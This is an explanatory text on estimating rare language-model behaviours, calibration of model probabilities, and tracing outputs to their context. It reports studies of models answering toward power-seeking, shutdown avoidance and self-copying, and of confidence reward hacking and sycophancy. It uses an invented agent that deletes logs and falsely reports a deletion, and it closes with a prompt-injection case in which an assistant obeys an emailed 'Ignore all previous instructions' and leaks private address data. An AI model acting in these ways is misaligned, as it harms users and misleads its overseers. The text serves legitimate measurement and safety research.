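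Multiplying the 0.99 by the probability of the recorded reasoning doesn't fix this, because the product is the probability of that exact chain of thought followed by that action. If the reasoning is 1,000 tokens long and averages 0.5 nats per token, the product is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is a valid lower bound on the action's overall probability of 0.05 but far too small to be useful. The 0.99 isn't a bound in either direction, since an action's probability after one particular chain of thought can be higher or lower than its overall probability.

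An investigator can estimate the sum by sampling new chains of thought from the prompt and averaging the action's probability after each. A few chains are enough if the reasoning leaves the choice open, so that the agent deletes with a probability of about 0.05 whatever it has written. In the table's example, averaging is barely better than counting deletions, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which conclusion the reasoning will reach. Once the reasoning is written, the probability of deletion is close to either 1 or 0, so the log-probabilities add little to a record of what the agent did.

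In a longer run, tool results and users' replies vary too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a probability for a whole conversation requires a model of how the user would respond. An agent that searches the web needs something similar for the search engine. It is therefore important to say where a behaviour probability starts. "The agent had a 5% chance of deleting the logs" could refer to the original request or to the moment after it found the disk full, and the two figures may be very different. (Restarting from different points can also help to find out what led to an action.)

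### Three stand-ins for a behaviour

Developers often want to know how likely a bad behaviour is across all the prompts a model will receive, most of which nobody has seen yet. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied this using each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of prompts by testing a model on a few hundred.

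Their main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. No sum over all useful answers was available, so they used three stand-ins.

The probability of *a specific output* is the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, as described earlier. It takes little compute to calculate, but it excludes even the same sentence with two ingredients swapped.

The keyword probability is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the prompt and the sentence's earlier words. It takes equally little compute and is usually much higher. But it applies only if an attacker can prefill the earlier words, because the model might almost never write them itself. The 0.99 after a chain of thought has the same limitation.

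*Repeated sampling.* The researchers drew 100 responses to each prompt, or 500 for substances where the keyword rarely appeared, and counted the share that contained the keyword anywhere. This comes closest to measuring the behaviour but takes far more computation. It is still an indirect measure, because a response can mention an ingredient without giving usable instructions, and 100 samples are too few to measure a probability much below 1%.

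### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big enough sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel family, fits their data. They don't prove this, but they motivate it by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training.

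The method has five steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability *p* for each of *m* test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The inner logarithm gives the surprisal, and the outer one spreads out the values at the top. A higher score still means a higher probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share *S* of prompts that score higher. Under the Gumbel assumption, the logarithm of *S* falls along a straight line in this region, so fit log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
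4. For a deployment with *n* prompts, find the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The effect is that the surprisal of the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose testing shows that it halves:

| Prompts | Surprisal for the worst prompt (nats) | Elicitation probability |
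|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

The first two rows would come from testing and the last two from the forecast. In testing, the behaviour would look practically impossible, but among 100,000 prompts there would probably be one that produces it about 8% of the time.

The researchers compared the Gumbel forecast with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal baseline). They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, with two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. For the specific outputs, the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

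The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, against 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually roughly right but can sometimes be far off. Using more test prompts improved the forecasts. They depend on only ten data points, though, and Jones and colleagues warn that they can change with a different set of test prompts.

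They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, using the keywords. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. A further forecast was of the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers every prompt once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt produces the behaviour can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. With 500,000 prompts at one in a million each, it is 39%. The Gumbel forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

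These results for specific outputs and keywords are about wording. The test with repeated sampling is better evidence about behaviour, though it covered only 10,000 prompts and one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the worst prompt's elicitation probability rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time. The error was smaller partly because the task was easier, with at most 10,000 prompts per deployment and probabilities high enough to measure by sampling.

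Another experiment used questions with only two answers, so each behaviour had one wording and the answer's probability was the behaviour's probability. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and asked whether the model would seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability for the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution, though, that this measures how a model answers a test, and it may act differently when a task is open-ended.

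The method also assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to a model's refusals would violate that assumption.

### Borrowing samples from a worse model

Angell and colleagues wanted to measure the probability of any harmful response, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They first showed that a single response per request can miss harmful behaviour that repeated sampling finds. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models that had received safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

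Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling, which also serves to estimate a string's probability over its possible tokenisations. Here the samples come from an altered model *Q* that misbehaves more often, and a correction makes up for the alteration:

P(behaviour) ≈ (1/*K*) Σ *h*(outputₖ) × P(outputₖ) / *Q*(outputₖ)

*K* is the number of samples, and *h* is 1 if a language-model judge labels the output harmful and 0 if not. Suppose half of the altered model's outputs are harmful, and each of these is 500 times less probable under the real model. The estimated probability of a harmful output from the real model is then 0.5 × 1/500, or one in a thousand. The probability of an exact output doesn't measure how likely the behaviour is, but the ratio of its probabilities under the two models lets us use a count of the altered model's harmful outputs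 to estimate how often the real model produces them.

The researchers built the altered model using activation steering. They recorded the network's internal values on harmful and harmless examples and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of that difference to the internal values while the model runs makes harmful responses more common.

The ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it can vary widely between outputs. If its logarithm typically varies by 5 nats from one output to the next, some outputs get about 150 times the usual weight, and a few samples can determine the result. To reduce this variation, Angell and colleagues blended the altered model's probabilities with the real model's at every token, and switched to the real model after a set number of tokens. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the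 ratio. The researchers tuned the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests.

The estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviours. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions.

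The probabilities depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the paraphrases deceptive. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how likely the behaviour is on a slightly different one. But estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

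The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations. In principle it extends to reasoning models, but the ratio then has to cover the chain of thought as well as the answer, even if the judge scores only the answer. A long chain adds many more tokens to the product, which makes the importance weights harder to control.

Dorman and colleagues sample rare outputs without building a second model. They start with one completion, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring completions that score higher on some measure. They repeat this many times at several strengths of preference, then correct for the preference to recover the original probabilities.

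They tried this on the children's-story model, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Some estimates at the extremes were still changing as the runs got longer, so those are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour. Reading difficulty works, but "deleted the logs" is either true or false, so someone would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came to deleting them.

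### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting turns one very small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event is beyond the reach of a few hundred samples, but six stages with a one-in-ten chance each are not:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(event | last stage)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. Their program draws a set of prompts, measures each response and keeps, say, the tenth of prompts with the longest responses. It builds a full new set by making small random changes to these prompts, keeping a changed prompt only if its response is still above the cut-off. It then selects the top tenth again and repeats the process. If 30 of 100 prompts reach the target length after three such rounds,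 the estimated probability that a prompt from the original source would reach it is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

The method needs only the model's responses, so it works through an ordinary API. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. But the probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, which the program generates by using another model to convert random numbers into tokens. Eshra and colleagues say the results are suitable for comparing models under common conditions, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness in these figures comes from the prompts. The agent's 40%, by contrast, describes random draws of tokens after one fixed prompt.

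Such estimates are hard to check because the true values are usually unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used an existing set of tests whose answers had been established using about 4.3 billion random inputs. The task was to estimate how often a tiny model's top choice is one particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

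Importance sampling over input texts often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. An older method that recombines parts of the network's internal values avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to those internal values, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

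The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. The older method did better when the penalty was heavy, because it was less prone to underestimating. The tests used single tokens and models of one to four layers, so they don't show which method is best for a whole behaviour in a large model. However, they show that an estimate of exactly zero from one of these methods may only mean that the search failed.

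### When counting is better

Plain sampling is the better choice whenever the behaviour is common enough to appear in the samples. If 40 of 100 runs report a deletion, the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 31% to 50%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for such intervals. That is usually precise enough to settle whether the behaviour was typical. For the agent that deletes the logs in 5% of runs, 5 deletions in 100 give an interval of about 2% to 11%, which is wide but rules out the 0.99 in the log as the probability of deletion.

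Rerunning the agent and counting how often the behaviour occurs accounts for reasoning and tool use without extra mathematics or an altered model. Each run has to start from the same context, with the files and tools reset. The confidence interval shows how precisely the runs have measured the rate. Importance sampling, which reweights samples from an altered model, can give a wrong estimate with a narrow interval if that model never produces some common form of the behaviour, because the samples won't show that anything is missing.

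The rarer the behaviour, the wider the interval is relative to the estimate. Ten occurrences in 10,000 runs give a range of 0.048% to 0.18% by the Clopper–Pearson method, which Angell and colleagues used for their own counts. If the behaviour never occurs in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper limit is about 0.03%, which could still mean hundreds of cases a day for a model that handles a million daily requests. For short responses, the special methods start to be worth the effort when the rate is below roughly one in a thousand. An agent's run can take hours, so counting becomes impractical for agents at higher rates than that, but the special methods have had little testing on such runs.

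Errors by the judge limit all of these methods. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. About 99% of the flagged outputs will be harmless, and the estimated rate will be about a hundred times too high. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error, so someone has to read the flagged outputs.

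## Does a high probability mean the model's statement is likely to be true?

A high probability is evidence that a statement is true only if the model's probabilities match how often statements of that kind are true. Suppose that in 95 of 100 runs an agent reports that it deleted the logs, but a permissions setting blocks the command every time. The agent has about a 95% probability of making this report, even though the report is always false.

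A statement's log-probability measures exactly how likely the model is to write it, but only tests against the facts can show how well that number predicts whether the statement is true. The results can vary with the model, the kind of question and the stage of training.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated on a set of questions if about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other probability. Most tests use lettered multiple-choice questions, because each answer is then a single token and its wording doesn't matter. An operator could do the same by asking the agent after each task whether the log files are gone, with A for yes and B for no, and then checking the disk. Here are invented results for 100 such questions, grouped by the probability of the letter the agent chose:

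| Probability of chosen letter | Answers | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average probability|

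The table's ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero, given enough answers. With few answers, chance alone produces gaps, and the formula ignores their direction, so they don't cancel. In the last row, 40 right answers out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%, so the agent is probably overconfident there. The gap in the first row could easily be luck.

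Probabilities can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. If the agent gave every answer a probability of 0.72 and was right 72% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but the right and wrong answers would have the same probability. The AUC measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

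### Why text prediction rewards calibration

Pretraining adjusts a network to lower the average surprisal of real text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this favours calibration with a model that gives its preferred answers 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The average surprisal of the true answer is then

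−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

If the model lowered its probability from 70% to 60%, its average surprisal would fall to 0.673 nats, the lowest value possible without better knowledge of the answers. Training that minimises surprisal therefore pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often it is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this from single tokens to meanings. They prove that a model is calibrated over groups of answers if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its average surprisal. An example of such an adjustment is making every wording of the top answer less likely whenever that answer has a probability of 70%. They assume that pretraining makes these adjustments when they lower surprisal and are easy to learn. This assumption is plausible but only partly proved.

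This kind of adjustment is easy only if the network can predict its answer before it generates the first token. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, so it must already have an estimate of how often its answer will be Paris. This is realistic for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation.

If most documents repeat a myth, a model that predicts them well will give the myth a high probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with false but appealing answers, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Post-training improved GPT-4's score a great deal.

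### What reinforcement learning rewards instead

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score well. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new distribution ‖ reference distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible distribution under this objective is

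P_new(output) = P_ref(output) × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Substituting this distribution into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β × KL(new ‖ P_new), which is largest when the new distribution equals P_new.

Suppose the reference model gives "I deleted the logs" a probability of 0.6 and "I archived the logs" 0.4, and a grader gives the first message one more point of reward. With a β of 0.5, the odds of the first message rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*² = 11.1, and its probability rises to about 0.92. The model has received no new evidence about the logs. If the grader had preferred the second message by the same margin, that message's probability would have risen from 0.4 to about 0.83.

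Rewarding only correct answers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 60% of a large set of questions, and the model can't tell which ones it will get wrong. If it gives its first choice 60% of the time and the alternative otherwise, it is right on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the questions. If it always gives its first choice, it is right on 60%. The reward therefore favours certainty, although the evidence supports only 60%. The average difference in reward between the two answers is 0.2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 for the first choice with a β of 0.5, and 0.99 with a β of 0.05.

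Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a similar argument about common training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They expect repeated updates to push outputs with even slightly higher rewards towards near-certainty. They extend the argument to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO's objective, they argue, depends on how far the model has moved the probabilities of the two responses apart, not on how often either should occur. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of example responses, should preserve calibration if the examples are representative.

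The formula shows what can happen under these rewards, but a given training run may differ because its reward could happen to favour calibrated probabilities, and because real training only approximates the optimum. Only experiments can measure the size of the effect.

### Evidence from base models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of this in modern language models. It tested Anthropic's own models, which ranged from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, including questions from BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of tasks. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration was fairly good even on TruthfulQA when the model could see the options before choosing.

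The answer format strongly affected the results. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. The same could happen when an operator offers an agent the option "the logs are in some other state".

Nakkiran and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a high probability for the meaning of an open-ended answer makes it likely to be true. They ran over 650 evaluations on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

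Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Writing a chain of thought first made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over other answers was often small. If 30 of 50 chains reach the same answer, the confidence is 60%, but the accuracy of such answers may be close to 100%.

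This fits the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the link between prediction and calibration by training small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models tended to be well calibrated where the add-ons predicted well.

### What post-training changes

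The best-known evidence comes from the GPT-4 report. OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on a subset of MMLU, and plotted them against how often the options were right. The base model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, but after post-training they were well away from them. This loss of calibration probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

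How well probability predicts accuracy also differs a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, but GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were also miscalibrated over meanings, usually because they were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO. This supports the view that the training objective matters, not just whether a model gets further training, though the comparison covers a single family of small models.

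In a more controlled comparison in 2026, Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it in three ways on the same data for seven benchmark tasks. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other.

| Version | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
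| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE by nearly four-fifths on the same kinds of task it used for training. Xie and colleagues write in their summary that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but in their table both have a lower ECE than the starting model. They explain that accuracy rose while the probabilities stayed extreme, which mechanically narrowed the gap between the two. Even if that is right, the experiment doesn't show that further reinforcement learning makes the ECE worse.

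*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) is evidence, despite its title, that a bad reward doesn't always ruin calibration quickly. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers and to use confident language, then tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance would often produce (p = 0.38). Sahoo attributes the small effect partly to the short training run and partly to the model's resistance to the planted errors.

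van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, did see it get worse. Reinforcement learning with an existing model of human preferences raised the ECE of two small models on two sets of arithmetic problems. For Gemma 2 2B on grade-school problems, it went from 0.122 to 0.178. Accuracy also fell in all four cases, however, so some of the larger gap may come from more mistakes and not from higher confidence.

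Given these results, it is unsafe to read a post-trained agent's probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance that its statement is true. The results don't justify lowering every probability by a standard amount either, because the error ranges from negligible to severe and agents are sometimes underconfident.

### Ranking answers when the level is off

Badly calibrated probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on the seven tasks. The average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26, which is poor, but the average AUC was between 0.75 and 0.81. This means that, on average, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in at least three out of four comparisons.

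The way of computing the confidence affected this. Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total for all the permitted answers:

confidence = P(chosen answer) / Σ P(permitted answer)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.1 and the rest belongs to tokens such as "The", the confidence in "yes" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. On one set of yes-or-no questions, this normalization raised a model's AUC from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.79. The raw probability had mostly measured whether the model would answer in the required format.

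Ranking answers by the model's confidence is enough to decide which ones to work on further. In one experiment, a model first answered trivia questions from memory, and a program looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. Looking up documents for every question raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. Looking them up for only the least confident quarter of answers raised it by 9.1 points, about half as much.

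The system was hard to adjust because most of the confidences were near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, and a threshold of 0.7 achieved 95% of the possible gain by looking up 58% of the questions. An operator who wants a person to review the agent's doubtful reports would have the same difficulty if the probabilities were bunched near 0 or 1.

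### Recalibration

Recalibration uses known answers to adjust a model's probabilities so that they better estimate whether its answers are correct. The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses the same formula as the temperature setting, but applies it to the probabilities an investigator reads instead of those used for sampling. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that it consistently helped with question-answering models of the time.

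Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three tests. With two options, that temperature raises the odds to the power of 1/2.5, or 0.4. In the invented table, an answer with a probability of 0.96 has odds of 24, which become 3.6, or a probability of 0.78. The share of correct answers in that group was 0.80. Adjusting each row's average the same way lowers 0.80 to 0.64 and 0.60 to 0.54, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to about 0.03.

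One temperature can work this well if training has sharpened all the probabilities in the same way. In the formula for the optimum, that happens when the reward for each output is proportional to its old log-probability, plus a constant, because multiplying by exp(reward / β) then raises every old probability to a fixed power. A grader that rewards some claims for other reasons introduces errors that no temperature can correct. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

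Sahoo used a more flexible method, matrix scaling, which multiplies the log-probabilities of the options by a fitted table of numbers and can change which option has the highest probability. Fitting it on 200 questions reduced the ECE on the other 800 by 40% to 64%, depending on the version of the model. The version trained to agree with wrong answers ended with an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a version with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.060 for the starting model.

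Recalibration changes the estimate of whether a statement is true, but not how often the model makes it. If the agent's chosen letter had a probability of 0.96, the program still writes it in 96% of runs, even though 0.78 is the better estimate of the probability that the logs are gone. The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia to train a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. A correction fitted to exam questions may therefore fail on reports about a server, so somebody has to check a sample of those reports.

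*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that its own recalibration method may lead users to place more trust in answers that can still be wrong. Even with perfect calibration, one in 25 statements given a probability of 0.96 will be false.

### Rewards that pay for honest confidence

Developers can also build calibration into the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study models that give an answer and state a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. One reward that works combines a point for correctness with the Brier score, a penalty for the squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

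- if the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)²
- if it is wrong, the reward is −*c*²

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is 2*pc* − *c*². This is largest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

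Without the point for correctness, the scheme can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of at best −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.24 when *p* is 60%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on practical datasets. They prove that the combined reward prevents this as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than the point for correctness.

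van Niekerk and colleagues tried something riskier, rewarding a model for its own confidence without checking any answers. They generated ten chains of thought per question and measured the average gap between the two most likely tokens across each final answer. They then trained the model to prefer the chains with larger gaps. On easy science questions this cut the ECE of Gemma 2 2B from 0.161 to 0.051. The model was right 97% of the time, so nearly all of the original error must have been underconfidence, and a reward for confidence would naturally help. On grade-school arithmetic the ECE barely moved, and a variant that used DPO made it worse on the science questions.

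### Confidence stated in words

Tan and colleagues study schemes that train the confidence a model states in its text, which is different from its token probabilities. If the agent writes "I am 80% sure the logs are gone", the token "80" might itself have a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. Users can ask for a stated confidence even when the API returns no log-probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of the token for "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This method works for free-form statements, unlike the probability of the text itself.

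In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder studied stated probabilities in nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The models had to decide whether to test patients for kidney disease, work out who was the werewolf in a party game, and predict the results of social science experiments. For each case, the model was given 16 questions, including one that called for a numerical probability and others that called for a rating, a choice or a bet.

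They then assumed that all 16 responses reflected a single hidden degree of belief between 0 and 1. They estimated it from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted nearly as well as the belief inferred from all the other responses, achieving over 90% of its performance above chance. If the inferred belief ordered 90% of pairs correctly, for instance, the stated probability would order at least 86% correctly. Weaker models' stated probabilities were considerably less informative. Those models also applied different cut-offs to equivalent decisions, often requiring a higher degree of belief when the choice was framed as a bet.

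The 90% figure measures how well the model's own responses can be predicted, not whether those responses are true. An agent can consistently say it is 95% sure the logs are gone, bet on it and advise against checking, even if the logs are still there. Stated probabilities, like token probabilities, therefore need to be tested against outcomes.

These probabilities also depend on the reasoning that comes before them. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write five separate chains of thought about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the chains accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. It is therefore better to compare probabilities from several new chains, as with the probability of an action.

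## Can log-probabilities show what led to the output?

The difference between two log-probabilities can show what led to an output, but a single log-probability can't. An investigator can score the same text twice, changing one thing in the context, and the difference between the scores is the effect of that change on the text's log-probability.

Suppose the agent read a message saying that the disk was full before it wrote "I deleted the logs." The sentence has a log-probability of −1.58 with the message in the context. In this invented example, it has −6.20 when the investigator removes the message:

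| Token | With "disk full" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.11 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| deleted | −0.51 | −4.60 | 4.09 |
| the | −0.69 | −0.75 | 0.06 |
| logs | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| . | −0.22 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Total | −1.58 | −6.20 | 4.62 |

The message made this text about 100 times more likely, since *e* to the power of 4.62 is about 100. Most of that increase comes from the word "deleted".

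This is a causal claim, because scoring the text twice is an experiment. Only the message changes, while the weights, the output and the rest of the context stay the same, so the message must account for any difference beyond small numerical errors. The law of likelihood uses the same kind of ratio to compare guesses about an unknown context. Here the investigator knows both contexts, and the ratio measures how much the message affects the output's probability.

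The claim covers only this wording in this context. It doesn't show that full disks generally lead the agent to delete files, or that the agent would have left the logs alone without the message. It also depends on the comparison used, since replacing the message with "disk 40% full" could give a different score from deleting it. A large ratio doesn't mean the output was likely, because a text that becomes 100 times likelier may only have gone from one in a billion to one in ten million.

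### Scoring every part of the context

Usually nobody knows beforehand which part of a long context led to the output. The simplest way to find out is to remove each part in turn, score the same output again, and rank the parts by how far the score falls. MExGen, a system from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), can work this way. To limit the number of model runs, it starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and words.

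MExGen removes parts of the context and can score the original output after each removal by its average log-probability per token. Dividing by length doesn't distort the comparison, because the output is the same each time. For models that return only text, it generates a new answer after each removal and measures how similar that answer is to the original. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born. Removing "in Houston" from the context changes the answer from Houston to "Not in the context", so "in Houston" gets a high score.

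On summarisation and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of the text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities, which is useful for people studying closed models. MExGen's explanations were also more faithful than the explanations models gave of their own answers, meaning that the parts of the input MExGen ranked highest had more effect on the output.

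An agent's context also has an order, because each tool result arrives after some steps and before others. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, add the history back one piece at a time and score the agent's final action after each addition:

gain from piece *i* = log P(action | pieces 1 to *i*) − log P(action | pieces 1 to *i* − 1)

In one of their cases, a user asks an assistant to read an email containing a planted instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the assistant follows that instruction. The largest gain came from the tool result containing the email. Within that result, the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" scored highest.

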